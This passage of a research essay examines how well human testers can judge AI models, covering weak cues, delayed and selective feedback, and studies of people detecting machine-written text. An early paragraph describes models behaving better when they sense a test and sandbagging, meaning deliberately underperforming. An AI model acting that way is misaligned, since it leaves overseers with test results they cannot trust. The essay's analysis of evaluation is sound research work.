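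Testers are more likely to lack cues when they judge capability and behaviour, because their conversations differ from those of real users. Testers write their own prompts, usually know a good deal about AI and tend to stop after a short exchange. Real users bring vaguer questions, long histories and problems that no tester thought of. If a fault appears only in the fortieth message of a conversation with a distressed person, even an observant tester will find no cue to it in a session of ten brisk messages.

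Unlike fires or the weather, a language model may also respond to being tested. Developers and outside researchers have reported that some recent models write in their reasoning, before answering, that a scenario looks like a test. If a model behaves better when its input looks like a test, its good behaviour in front of a tester is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its real ability, would likewise make test results a less reliable guide to what the model can do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* points out that a model aiming for a particular low score would have to predict which questions it could answer, and reports that the models it tested were poor at this. That weakness would not prevent cruder sandbagging, such as failing every question on a dangerous subject.

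It is unclear how much this distorts an ordinary spot check. Everyday prompts contain fewer signs of a test than an elaborate staged scenario does. But the tester cannot measure the distortion by reading the replies more closely, because a model that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only in tests would look the same in the session.

### Which verdicts have cues to rest on

The case that testers have valid cues is strongest for judgments of style and identity. A single reply usually contains enough information to tell one company's model from another's, and a few dozen may be enough to tell two versions apart. Testers also have valid cues to whether a model got a particular task right when they can run the program or look up the quotation. When they can't check the answer, they have little to go on except fluency and stated confidence, which are both weak cues.

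Cues about a model's general capability are only partly reliable. If the model stays the same, its success rate on 200 tasks of one kind is a good guide to how it will do on the next task of that kind. People's expectations go wrong when they generalize to a different kind of task. It is still unknown how much of this error comes from people's habits and how much comes from model failures that have no learnable pattern.

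Rare and harmful behaviour has the weakest cues, partly because it is rare. Kahneman and Klein class the prediction of loan defaults as a low-validity task simply because so few borrowers default. The lens model, which measures a cue by its correlation with the outcome, shows how severe this effect can be. A warning sign might appear in 90% of the conversations that will turn harmful and in only 5% of the rest. If half of all conversations turned harmful, the sign would correlate 0.85 with the outcome. If one in 10,000 did, the correlation would be about 0.04, and only about one in 560 of the conversations with the sign would turn harmful. Even an ideal judge who relied on the sign could then predict almost nothing.

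Red teams get around this by finding prompts that trigger the fault more often. If the prompts trigger it half the time, the sign becomes informative again, but only about similar prompts. Nobody knows whether a model's ordinary conversations contain any early sign of a fault that no one has imagined.

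## What testers learn about whether their verdicts were right

Testers learn whether some verdicts were right much sooner than others. A tester who predicts that a program written by a model will crash can run it and find out within a minute, but a tester who judges a new version fit to launch may wait months to find out, or may never know.

### Predictions that a tester can check at once

Testers get fast feedback when they predict whether a model's answer is correct and check it straight away, for example by running a program, looking up a quotation or redoing a sum. They can do this dozens of times in an afternoon with the same version of the model, and little can happen between the prediction and the result to make the feedback misleading.

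Like weather forecasters, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers get regular feedback, and *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* cites some evidence that they show little or no overconfidence. By contrast, when Lee Ross and colleagues ran experiments with more than 10,000 judgements, people were roughly 10% to 15% overconfident in predicting their own and others' behaviour.

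Testers can measure their own overconfidence by writing down a probability before each check. If a tester gives 50 answers an 80% chance of being correct and only 30 are, the tester is overconfident, because bad luck alone would very rarely produce so large a gap. Writing the number down first is important because a tester who has just watched a program crash can easily believe that it looked wrong all along.

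The fast loop can still mislead a tester who checks only the answers that look doubtful. Suppose a tester reads 100 answers, checks the 20 most suspicious and finds that 12 are wrong, which may feel like skill. If 12 of the other 80 answers are also wrong (15%), the tester does have a useful ability to spot errors, despite missing half of them. If 48 of the 80 are wrong (60%), the tester would have done just as well by picking 20 answers at random. Checking ten of the 80 at random would usually show which case applies, since the tester should find one or two errors in the first and about six in the second.

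Seeing many results does not guarantee skill either. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts and managers, who had many chances to learn which players would do well but often overlooked important variables and gave too much weight to things like a player's appearance.

Even when the fast feedback loop works, testers improve only at the judgements it scores. Expertise is usually fractionated, so a tester who is very good at spotting broken code may still be a poor judge of which versions will upset the public.

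### From the test session to public use

Suppose a tester spends two days with a candidate version and reports that it gives in too easily when users disagree. The people who decide on the launch weigh this report against the automated evaluations and an A/B test. They may launch the version, ask engineers to alter it, or withhold it. If they launch it, some users may run into the fault and complain. The tester finds out whether the verdict was right only if somebody at the company notices the complaints, connects them with the report and tells the tester.

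OpenAI describes the first half of this process in some detail but does not mention keeping a running score of individual testers' verdicts, either in the current process or in its list of planned improvements. It may keep one privately.

Launches are also infrequent. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so its testers saw at most five public outcomes for that model. Having few cases need not rule out expertise, because people can also learn from cases they did not handle. Kahneman and Klein suggest that fire commanders learn partly from fires they have imagined and discussed with colleagues over the years. Testers can likewise study other companies' launches. But people mostly discuss the launches that went badly, so testers hear little about worrying signs that did not lead to problems.

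How soon feedback arrives depends on the fault. A company may hear within days about a fault that shows up in ordinary conversations, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update. A fault that affects a few vulnerable people after weeks of use would take far longer to surface. By then the tester may be working on the next version and only vaguely remember their original impression.

When an outcome does arrive, its cause may be unclear. A company may combine many small changes in one update and change other parts of the product the same day. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how, in August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, introduced a system that automatically chose which model answered each query, and removed older models that people liked. Complaints filled a ChatGPT forum almost immediately. Some users had lost workflows that depended on an older model,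 and others felt that the system was sending their questions to the wrong model. A tester who had predicted that people would dislike GPT-5's replies could have taken the backlash as confirmation, although much of it might have occurred with a better model.

Companies can also change a model's behaviour after launch by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. If a fault that a tester predicted never appears, the tester may have been wrong, or the company may have quietly fixed it.

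Psychologists have long regarded this kind of learning as harder than learning in a laboratory. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, summarise three reasons given by Berndt Brehmer. Outside the laboratory, people may not know that there is anything to learn. Even if they do, they may not know what it is, and they often cannot tell afterwards whether they have learned it. An uneventful launch presents all three difficulties, because nothing about it prompts the tester to check whether an earlier worry was mistaken.

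Uneventful launches may also make testers less alert to rare failures. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, discuss the common finding that people who learn from experience in repeated decisions behave as if rare events were less likely than they are. Researchers still disagree about why. One explanation is that people rely on small samples of past cases, which often contain no rare events. Another is that a sizeable minority of people are strongly short-sighted. The experiments did not involve AI testers, but a tester who remembers the last five launches, all trouble-free, also has a small sample with no failures in it.

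### The versions that nobody released

When a company withholds a version because a tester objected to it, nobody finds out how it would have fared. The psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth (1978) studied this kind of selective feedback to explain why people have great confidence in poor judgement. They considered judgements that lead to an action, whose outcome then serves as evidence of the judge's accuracy. The judge typically sees only how the accepted cases turn out. For example, a personnel manager who hires only high scorers never sees how the low scorers would have performed.

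Their model shows how three other factors can then produce good results for a judge with little or no ability: the base rate of success among the candidates, the selection ratio (the share of candidates that the judge accepts), and the treatment effect (whatever the decision itself does to the outcome). The 1981 review reports that people could learn and keep overconfidence in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions.

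An invented case shows how this could happen to a tester. A company tries out 40 candidate versions. The tester flags eight, and the company withholds them. It releases the other 32, and two fail in public use. The tester has seen 30 of the 32 approved versions succeed, a rate of 94%. The table gives three possibilities for the withheld versions, each of which would leave the tester with this same record.

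| Tester | Defective among the 8 withheld | Defective among the 32 released | Defective among all 40 | Share of defective versions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 6 | 2 | 8 (20%) | 75% |
| Flags at random | 0.5 on average | 2 on average | 2.5 (about 6%) | 20% on average |
| Always wrong when flagging | 0 | 2 | 2 (5%) | 0% |

A short formula explains why the record cannot distinguish them. Let d be the share of all versions that are defective, s the share of defective versions that the tester catches, and a the share of versions that the company releases. The failure rate among released versions is then

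f = d·(1 − s)/a

The company knows that a is 0.8 and f is 0.0625, so d·(1 − s) must equal 0.05. This equation alone can't determine both d and s, because it can hold for a skilled tester who faces many bad versions or an unskilled one who faces few. To learn s, the company must either estimate d independently or find out what was wrong with the eight withheld versions.

Memory could make the problem worse. Einhorn and Hogarth's review describes experiments in which people kept track of how many times something happened, but not how often it happened per opportunity. Working out a rate also requires noticing the times it didn't happen. A tester may therefore remember three good catches without knowing how many flags they raised to get them.

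When engineers alter a flagged version, they create a treatment effect. If users like the altered version after launch, the tester concludes that the flag was right, though the original might have done equally well. This feedback is misleading as well as incomplete, which makes the environment wicked even in Kahneman and Klein's narrower sense.

Einhorn and Hogarth illustrate the same problem with a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip generously. He gives those customers better service, they leave better tips, and his belief seems correct. He could test it by giving some promising customers poor service and some unpromising ones good service, but if his judgement is sound, the experiment will cost him money. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people who understood this dilemma would necessarily choose to find out whether their judgement was sound.

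An AI company has a similar choice, but other people would bear some of the harm. In the invented case, the company could learn a lot about the tester's accuracy by releasing just two of the eight flagged versions. If six of the eight are defective, both released versions will fail a little more than half the time. If the tester flags at random, both will fail less than one time in 200. But a company that believes a version is harmful should not release it to find out whether the tester was right.

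Sometimes an accident reveals how rejected candidates would have done. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) describe a case from 1979, when the Texas legislature made a medical school in Houston admit 50 more students late in the season. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely because of impressions from interviews. By the end of medical school and one further year of training, they showed no meaningful differences from the students first accepted in dropout, academic work, clinical work or honours. With only 50 such students, a small difference could have gone unnoticed, but the interviewers had clearly not been screening out people who would have failed. Without the legislature's intervention, the interviewers would have seen only the success of the students they chose.

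Dutch medical schools once let rejected applicants try again through a lottery. *Bachelor completion and dropout rates of selected, rejected and lottery-admitted medical students* uses that system to compare selected students with rejected ones who enrolled anyway. Similarly, when testers' complaints are mild, such as wordiness, a company could choose some of the versions at random and try them on a small number of users. When a complaint is serious, the company would have to withhold the version and examine it by other means, such as a larger set of test conversations.

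Users occasionally get a version that testers had doubts about. OpenAI, for example, launched the flattering GPT-4o update although some of its testers felt that the model was slightly off. The company has since committed to blocking launches over concerns about behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. This may well protect users, but fewer flagged versions will reach the public. The testers' flags will therefore have more influence, while the company will have fewer chances to learn how accurate they are.

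### The feeling of having learned something

Without outcome feedback, testers may rely on the sense that a long conversation has shown them what a model is like. Dana and colleagues tested that sense in interviews between people. They had 76 students interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict the student's grades for one term. In one group, the interviewee secretly switched to random answers halfway through, using a rule based on the first letters of the last two words in each question. None of the interviews broke down. Interviewers in this group rated the usefulness of what they had learned at 3.31 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.00 in the group that got honest answers to the same type of question. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

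Participants' predictions correlated 0.31 with students' actual grades when they had interviewed the student, and 0.61 when they had not met the student. In both cases they knew the student's earlier grades, which alone would have given a correlation of 0.65. Irrelevant detail from the interview apparently led them to neglect those grades, the best evidence they had. The loss of accuracy is less certain than the false sense of insight. The first experiment used only seven sets of grades, and the loss was close to zero in a second experiment, where participants watched interviews instead of conducting them.

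A test session should be more informative than an interview, because a tester sees the same kind of replies that users will receive, whereas an interviewer has to predict an applicant's coursework from their answers. The experiment still gives testers reason to doubt their sense of knowing a model well, because people felt just as well informed when half the answers were random.

### How many scored verdicts show skill

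Suppose a company managed to score every verdict. A tester predicts whether each version will succeed or fail. Half of the versions fail, and a coin flip would be right half the time. How many verdicts would the company need to tell a tester who is right 70% of the time from a coin flip?

By a common convention, a guesser should pass such a test no more than 5% of the time, and a tester with the stated skill should pass at least 80% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of verdicts is

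n = [(1.645·√(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842·√(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 36.5

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve for the 5% and 80% requirements. Rounding up gives 37 verdicts, with a pass mark of 24 correct. Identifying a better tester takes fewer verdicts. Eight are enough for a tester who is right 90% of the time, but one who is right 60% of the time requires about 150.

In the fast loop, a tester could make 37 predictions in a morning, but at five launches a year, 37 verdicts would take more than seven years. After the first year, only a perfect score would be good evidence that the tester wasn't guessing, since a guesser would get all five right about 3% of the time and at least four right about 19% of the time. A tester who is right 70% of the time would get all five right only 17% of the time.

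Adding more testers does not solve this. Ten testers who judge the same five launches give 50 verdicts, but there are still only five outcomes. With ten testers, someone is also likely to look skilled by luck. If all ten guess independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one gets four or more right. Kahneman and Klein warn that people who succeed by chance are prone to an illusion of skill, and colleagues who remember the successes may share it.

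The figure of 37 also depends on half of the versions failing. If the tester in the invented case was flagging at random, only about 6% of versions were defective. At that rate, someone who approved everything would be right 94% of the time without catching a fault. A fair test of the ability to catch faults needs enough faulty versions, which means 18 or 19 in a balanced set of 37. If 6% of versions are faulty, a company would need about 300 versions to get that many, which would take roughly 60 years at five a year.

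Testers can get results faster by breaking a verdict into smaller claims. A tester could predict that a version's replies will be longer, that it will refuse more medical questions and that it will abandon correct answers more often under pressure, instead of declaring it fit or unfit. Eight such claims about each of five versions would give 40 results in a year. Claims about the same version tend to succeed or fail together, so these 40 results would provide less evidence than 40 independent verdicts. They would also show only how well the tester judges length, refusals and so on. The tester would still have only five outcomes for checking the overall launch verdicts.

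Until a company has such a record, it has to choose whom to believe another way. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their peers' opinion, but Kahneman and Klein add that there should be evidence that this opinion reflects objectively successful performance. Confidence is a poor substitute for that evidence. In experiments by Sah and colleagues (2013), confident advisers who turned out to be wrong received low credibility ratings when people could see how accurate they were. When information about accuracy was unavailable or costly, confident advisers had more influence whether they were accurate or not. A launch meeting with no record of past verdicts resembles this second situation.

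### Verdicts with no agreed outcome

Waiting longer would not help testers check some verdicts, such as "this model writes better", because people do not agree on what would make them right. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model whose admirers praised its humour and taste more than its test scores. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, tried it and thought everything about it was a little better than before. He then put that impression to a public vote.

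Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price* reproduces Karpathy's description of the poll. Karpathy chose five amusing prompts and posted two answers to each on X, one from GPT-4.5 and one from an older model that he called "4". People voted for the better answer, and he revealed which was which after eight hours. Mowshowitz reports in *On GPT-4.5* that most voters preferred the older model's answer on four of the five prompts. *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* (2025), published by Blockchain News, a site that mainly covers cryptocurrency, gives GPT-4.5's share of the vote on the first three prompts as 56%, 43% and 35%, which is consistent with that count.

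Some people blamed the voters. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replied that ranking models by their writing requires an ability to recognise good writing, and that many people lack it. Nabeel Qureshi found the difference between the two poems stark and obvious. If they are right, the poll measured the public's taste and doesn't show that Karpathy's verdict was wrong.

The two models may instead have been nearly equal on these prompts. Mowshowitz voted without trying to guess the source and chose the older model's answer three times out of five. In those three cases he thought both answers were bad and chose the slightly less bad one. He also asked Claude to guess which model had written each answer, which answer the public would prefer and which answer was better, and its replies looked close to random.

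The poll also used very few prompts, only five. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports that the company's own human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of queries in three comparisons. If most voters would prefer GPT-4.5 on 57% of all prompts like Karpathy's, there would still be about an 11% chance that they would prefer GPT-4o on at least four of five prompts drawn at random. The poll is therefore compatible with a small real advantage for GPT-4.5, especially since Karpathy picked the prompts to be funny and each model gave only one answer to each.

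A larger poll would fix the small sample, but it would not answer the complaint about taste. Anyone who believes that good judges prefer GPT-4.5 can dismiss any public vote by saying that the voters were not good judges. Mowshowitz believes that taste refers to something real, but he sees the danger that it comes to mean whatever people with taste prefer. A tester who reasons that way can never find out that a verdict was wrong.

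Later events did not settle the question either. OpenAI's release notes, quoted in Willison (2025), listed both GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o among the models it would retire when GPT-5 arrived in August. The retirement is weak evidence about GPT-4.5's writing, because the model was expensive to run. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* includes OpenAI's launch statement, which had already raised the possibility of withdrawing the model from developers because of its cost.

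The same disagreement arose over GPT-5. An anonymous developer built a website where people could compare its answers with GPT-4o's without knowing which was which. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*, the results users posted were divided. Surge AI, which supplies human evaluators, found that its evaluators slightly preferred GPT-4o overall. It also described GPT-4o as a "sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 as a "polite professional". If two testers had disagreed about which model was the better conversationalist, this preference would not show who was right, because people may prefer flattery without being better off for it.

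A tester can make such a verdict checkable by restating it as a forecast, with the measure named in advance. "GPT-4.5 writes better" might become "professional editors who don't know the source will prefer its stories at least 60% of the time", or "people who try it for a month will choose to keep it". One forecast could turn out right and the other wrong, and the tester would learn something from each.

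What testers learn depends on the measure used to score their verdicts. OpenAI acknowledges that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can favour agreeable replies. A company that scored its testers against those ratings would give them quick, plentiful, easy-to-read feedback, but it would also teach them to approve models that flatter.

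## Recognising machine writing: experienced users against novices

A guess about whether a person or a language model wrote a text is either right or wrong, whereas people may never agree on whether one model writes better than another. Researchers can give the same texts to people with different amounts of experience and count their mistakes. The clearest measured advantage for experienced users of language models comes from such a test.

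### Nine readers and 300 articles

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine readers through a freelancing website. The test used 300 English non-fiction articles in five batches of 60. Half came from publications such as the Associated Press and the *New York Times*. A language model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles, with similar target lengths. Without being told which answers were right, readers decided whether a person or a model had written each article, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that influenced them and explained their reasons in a paragraph.

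The four non-expert readers had hardly used language models or had used them only for tasks other than writing. In the first batch, where GPT-4o wrote the machine articles, they identified 56.7% of the machine articles but also labelled about 52% of the human articles as machine-written, which is close to guessing. The five experts used models daily or weekly for writing work, and most were editors, proofreaders or writers. They identified 92.7% of the machine articles.

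The paper reports the experts' false-positive rate, the share of human articles they wrongly called machine-written, as 4.0% in a table and 3.3% in the text. The lower figure is probably correct, because the five experts' individual rates average 3.3%, or five mistakes in 150 judgements. The paper also gives two figures for the non-experts' rate, 51.7% and 52.5%. Each discrepancy amounts to a single judgement and does not affect the result.

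The non-experts were nearly as sure of themselves as the experts, with an average confidence of 4.03 against 4.39.

Only the experts went on to the later batches, which were meant to be harder. The table shows the percentage of machine-written articles that each expert caught, with the false-positive rate in brackets.

| Source of machine articles | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Majority vote |
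|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.7 (3.3) | 96.7 (0) | 86.7 (6.7) | 90.0 (6.7) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 (0) | 80.0 (30.0) | 100 (0) | 96.7 (13.3) | 93.3 (6.7) | 100 (0) |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100 (0) | 86.7 (10.0) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (10.0) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) |
| o1-pro | 96.7 (6.7) | 90.0 (10.0) | 16.7 (0) | 100 (0) | 93.3 (0) | 96.7 (0) |
| o1-pro, disguised | 90.0 (23.3) | 86.7 (10.0) | 0 (3.3) | 100 (0) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) |

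For the paraphrased batch, GPT-4o reworded its articles sentence by sentence. For the last batch, the researchers paid the experts to list the signs they looked for and compiled the lists into a guidebook. They then told o1-pro, OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model at the time, to avoid every sign in it.

The experts' majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, but a single expert was less reliable. If five people are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be wrong on fewer than 1% of articles. The experts probably made fairly independent mistakes, because they noticed different things. Only Expert 1 noticed that the machine articles often quoted people called Emily or Sarah, names that appeared in 63.3% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Expert 4 looked at how the article flowed and how specific its details were, and Expert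 5 looked at whether the quotations sounded like speech.

### What the experts noticed

Both groups looked at vocabulary, grammar and tone but interpreted them differently. Non-experts took any fancy or unusual word as a sign of a machine, whereas experts knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". The human articles contained more grammatical errors than the machine ones, but non-experts expected the opposite. Non-experts also attributed neutral prose to machines, which causes errors when the material includes news reports. In lens model terms, the non-experts had lower matching (G), and they sometimes read a cue in the wrong direction.

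Experts mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations and sentence structure in 35.9%. They also mentioned qualities that are harder to count, such as originality (23.7%) and the quality of quotations (22.3%). Quotations in machine articles tended to sound too formal and too much like the surrounding text.

Even a good cue can mislead. When experts mistook a human's article for a machine's, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the writer had used a word like "delve". Expert 2 relied on such words more than the others did and had never used Claude, which overuses different ones. On Claude's articles, this expert's detection rate fell from 96.7% to 80% and the false-positive rate rose from zero to 30%. Three other experts who had never used Claude each caught at least 96.7% of its articles, so most of what they had learned from ChatGPT evidently applied to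 Claude too.

### Why one expert failed on a newer model

OpenAI released o1-pro while the study was under way, so none of the experts had experience with a model of that kind. Four of them did about as well as before, but Expert 3 recognised only five of the 30 o1-pro articles.

Expert 3 had started to look for signs of a person instead of signs of a machine. None of this expert's explanations mentioned formality in the Claude and paraphrased batches, but two-thirds did for o1-pro. Expert 3 treated contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as evidence of a human author, but o1-pro used them freely. In the disguised batch, Expert 3 called 59 of the 60 articles human, and a person had written the remaining one.

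The other experts also paid more attention to human traits, but they relied on better ones. They noticed, for example, that journalists keep writing "says" where a model varies the verb with "notes" or "explains". Even the disguised articles contained a clue, because o1-pro put titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." before names far more often than human writers did.

Expert 3 used ChatGPT every day, so frequent use did not prevent the mistake. The experts as a group seemed to sense that the task had become harder, and their average confidence fell from 4.48 on the paraphrased articles to 4.21 on o1-pro's. But Expert 3 had no way to discover that the new rule was wrong. Seeing the correct answers to the fourth batch would have revealed the mistake before the fifth began.

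### How the researchers found their experts

Russell and colleagues chose their experts by performance, so the group was not a random sample of people who use language models for writing. They began with five readers, one of whom edited machine-written text every day and scored almost perfectly. They then recruited ten more people with similar backgrounds and gave each of them five of the hardest articles from the first batch. Five of the ten got at least four right, and four of those went on to score at least 54 out of 60 on the whole batch. These four joined the original top performer in the expert group.

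The experts scored 92.7% partly because the researchers chose them for doing well on those same articles. The other four batches are a fairer test. In those batches, the experts individually caught 85.5% of machine articles and mistook 6.2% of human ones for machine writing, so they were right about 90% of the time. That is still far better than the non-experts' 52% or so, although the non-experts never saw those batches.

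The six recruits who failed also used models often and edited or wrote for a living. Counting the original top performer, five of the 11 people recruited or identified for this background qualified, compared with none of the four non-experts. If the background made no difference and five of the 15 people happened to have the skill, there would still be about a 15% chance that none of the four non-experts had it. The comparison is also uneven, because the ten recruits had to pass a screening test of hard articles.

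The study's aim was to find the upper limit of human performance, and it is convincing evidence that some people have this skill and can apply it to models they have never used. The evidence that experience gave them the skill is weaker, because people who are already good at judging prose may be more likely to become editors.

### A randomised test of feedback

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, tested the effect of feedback. They showed 254 native Czech speakers pairs of passages about 100 words long. Both passages in a pair continued the same text, one written by its human author and the other by GPT-4o. Participants chose the one they thought was human and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either the correct answer after each of the 17 scored pairs or only their results at the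 end.

Accuracy was 65.1% with feedback and 55.4% without. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so the feedback probably caused the difference. In the feedback group, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial, while the other group did not improve. The 65.1% includes the early trials, so the feedback group was probably more accurate than that by the end.

The preprint *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports that participants tended to assume the more readable passage in a pair was the human one, although they found GPT-4o's passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Much of what they learned was to distrust this assumption. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were almost eight times as high when the human passage was the more readable one. With feedback, they were about three times as high, so 17 corrections weakened the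 assumption without removing it.

A few participants in the group without feedback were wrong nearly every time. They could evidently tell the passages apart but had the labels reversed. No one in the feedback group showed this pattern.

Feedback also changed how confidence related to accuracy. Average confidence was almost the same in both groups, at 4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without. But in the group without feedback, more confident answers were more often wrong, and those given a confidence of 7 were right less than half the time. In the feedback group, more confident answers were more often right, but this trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Feedback clearly stopped confidence from being misleading, but 17 pairs may not have been enough to make it a good guide to accuracy.

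### Learning from text whose author is known

The two studies seem to conflict on whether feedback is necessary. Milička and colleagues' participants needed it to improve, but Russell and colleagues' experts did very well without any.

The experts' experience probably explains this. An editor who asks ChatGPT for a draft knows who wrote it before reading it. Each draft is a labelled example, and so is each article the editor knows a colleague wrote. After reading hundreds of both kinds, the editor may have learned to tell them apart without ever guessing and being corrected. Children learn to recognise dogs partly this way, when an adult points at one and names it.

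This remains an inference, because Russell and colleagues did not observe how their experts had learned. Some may have had feedback at work, for instance from clients who admitted to using ChatGPT. But labelled exposure would explain why one of the four non-experts, who worked in finance and operations and used several models every day, did no better than the rest. Someone who reads a reply for information may pay little attention to its wording. This explanation would also fit Milička and colleagues' finding that people who often used language models were no more accurate than people who seldom did. Milička and colleagues asked participants how often they used the models, but not what for.

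A Japanese survey counts against the explanation. In *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked 390 adults how often they used language models for writing, and found no clear link with accuracy. However, their test was poorly suited to detecting one. Each participant judged only eight short texts, seven by different models and one by a person. The answer scale had seven points, and the researchers counted the middle one, "neither", as wrong. Someone choosing points at random would therefore have been right 43% of the time, and the participants recognised 43.7% of the machine texts. They did worst, at 24.9%, on ChatGPT with o1, which is from the same family as the model Expert 3 failed on.

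Earlier experiments suggest that a few labelled examples help only a little. According to Milička and colleagues, Elizabeth Clark and others compared three kinds of brief training in 2021, and only training with examples made a significant difference. Dibia (2026) reports in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* that people in that study reached about 55% accuracy. Feedback brought no improvement in an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues. More recently, *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) reported that middle-school pupils got better at spotting language models in a live group game as they played more, even though the models imitated the writing styles of particular players.

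On this evidence, people can probably learn what machine writing looks like through long exposure to text of known origin, without being told whether each of their judgements was right. But they don't learn from such exposure how often they are wrong, or that a cue has stopped working. Expert 3 lacked that information, as did the Czech participants who were most confident when they were mistaken.

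Ordinary readers also seldom get feedback on their guesses about authorship. Dibia studied 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books and found suspicions of machine authorship in every category, including gardening. Some reviewers of the same book independently cited concrete evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about formulaic writing. Neither group was likely to find out who had written the books.

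### Knowing the subject is not enough

Most recent studies find that people are poor at recognising machine writing. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices. In 17 of them, the researchers explicitly doubted that people could do better than chance, and in six they concluded that people could. Of the 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above 50% by Ramos's method.

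The participants in these studies included many professionals who were judging documents from their own fields:

- Twenty oral and maxillofacial surgeons identified the authorship of full-length research manuscripts 54% of the time.
- Seventeen members of a medical school's admissions committee were right about 56% of personal statements.
- University lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic passages and 64% of human ones.
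- Forty-five psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell a model's answers to newspaper readers' questions from an expert's.
- English instructors recognised machine translations into Arabic only 28% of the time, which suggests that they, too, were reading some cue the wrong way round.

*LLM or Human?* (2026) surveyed peer reviewers in human–computer interaction, whose guesses about who had written abstracts were not significantly better than chance.

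Ramos's method makes it hard for a small panel to count as better than chance, because it uses the number of raters as the sample size and ignores how many texts each rater judged. Five people who judged 90% of several hundred articles correctly would not pass. Two raters of applications to a physical therapy course, who were 97% and 99% accurate, did not pass either. The larger groups of professionals had enough raters to pass, but most did not do well.

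Subject expertise is different from experience with models. A surgeon can tell whether a claim about an operation is plausible, but that knowledge is little help in identifying who wrote a manuscript if a model gets most such claims right and expresses them smoothly. In several of the studies, evaluators judged the machine's documents better than the human ones. Expectations about quality can also mislead teachers. In a study that Milička and colleagues describe, experienced teachers did slightly better than chance on good essays but failed on weak ones, apparently because they did not realise that a model could write a bad essay when asked.

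By contrast, Russell and colleagues' experts all regularly used models to write, and most worked with prose, but the articles covered subjects from baseball to astronomy and required no specialist knowledge. The review does not record how much experience its participants had with models, so it cannot show whether the better raters were the heavier users. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* summarises a more direct comparison from a 2024 essay contest at the medical journal *Stroke*. The journal's editorial board members found it difficult to tell human essays from machine ones, but those who had used language models before were more accurate.

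In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people and found no significant difference between their ratings of human and machine text, but the comparison is weak because only about 2% of the items were human-written. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), from the same project, gives a more informative result. Participants recognised machine authorship in 58.6% of fake stories but in only 44.6% of true ones. They may have partly used what they knew to judge whether a story was true, then inferred from that who wrote it, which would be an instance of attribute substitution.

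It is also unclear whether familiarity with fake news helps. Loth and colleagues found that self-reported familiarity correlated with accuracy (r = 0.35) and described this as domain expertise. A companion paper, *Industrialized Deception* (2026), reports that familiarity correlates with greater suspicion but only negligibly with accuracy.

Some people who were not specially selected for this skill can recognise machine writing well when nobody has tried to hide its style. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, readers distinguished specialists' answers from chatbots' 83.1% of the time. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters successfully identified machine-written answers to an online survey. The researchers attributed this mainly to respondents making no effort to disguise the answers, and expected the method to work only "for the moment".

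### People, detectors and current models

In 2025, the experts also outperformed software, with one exception. Russell and colleagues ran the same 300 articles through several programs built to detect machine writing. The best version of Pangram, a commercial detector, caught 99.3% of the machine articles, the same as the experts' majority vote. Its false-positive rate was 2.7%, against zero for the majority vote, but it was more accurate than any single expert. GPTZero, another commercial detector, caught 85.3% overall but only 46.7% of the 30 disguised o1-pro articles. Binoculars, an open-source detector, caught two of the 30.

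General-purpose language models were not good at the task at that time. With the experts' guidebook, GPT-4o caught 78% of the machine-written articles, but it also mislabelled about one in ten human-written articles as machine-written.

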